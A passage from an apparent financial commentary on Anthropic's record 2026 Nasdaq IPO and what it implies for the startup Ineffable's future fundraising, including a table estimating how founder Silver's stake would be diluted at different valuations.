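Anthropic's IPO raised more than the company had planned. On 11 November, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* that Anthropic intended to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later, the sale had grown to 980 million shares at $83, for a total of $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* calls a record. The first trades were at $111.50, 34% above the IPO price, according to Constantin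 (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Google and Nvidia, both shareholders in Ineffable, were among the investors lined up in advance, so they were still putting money into AI labs after the fall.

Anthropic could show investors a large, fast-growing business, which Ineffable cannot do. Discovery Loop, Jeff Dean's new company, is a closer match because it too raised money mainly on its founders' reputations. It announced that it had closed its seed round about a month after the fall. That is encouraging for Silver, although Discovery Loop may have agreed on its price earlier, as Ineffable seems to have done.

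Ineffable probably has time to wait for a better market, since its seed money could pay for a year or two of heavy computing. If it had to raise money while prices were low, Silver would give up more of the company. Suppose he now holds 78%, the upper estimate, and Ineffable wants another $1.1 billion:

| Valuation before the new money | Share sold to new investors | Silver's remaining stake |
|---|---|---|
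| $5.1 billion, unchanged | 17.7% | 64% |
| $3.6 billion, 30% lower | 23.6% | 60% |

His stake could fall further if the seed investors, as venture investors often do, negotiated a clause that gives them extra shares when the company later sells stock for less than they paid.

By the time Ineffable needs more money, it will have spent several hundred million dollars on computing, so the next investors will also have more to judge than the first ones did. They will be able to ask what the superlearner can do that a language model cannot.
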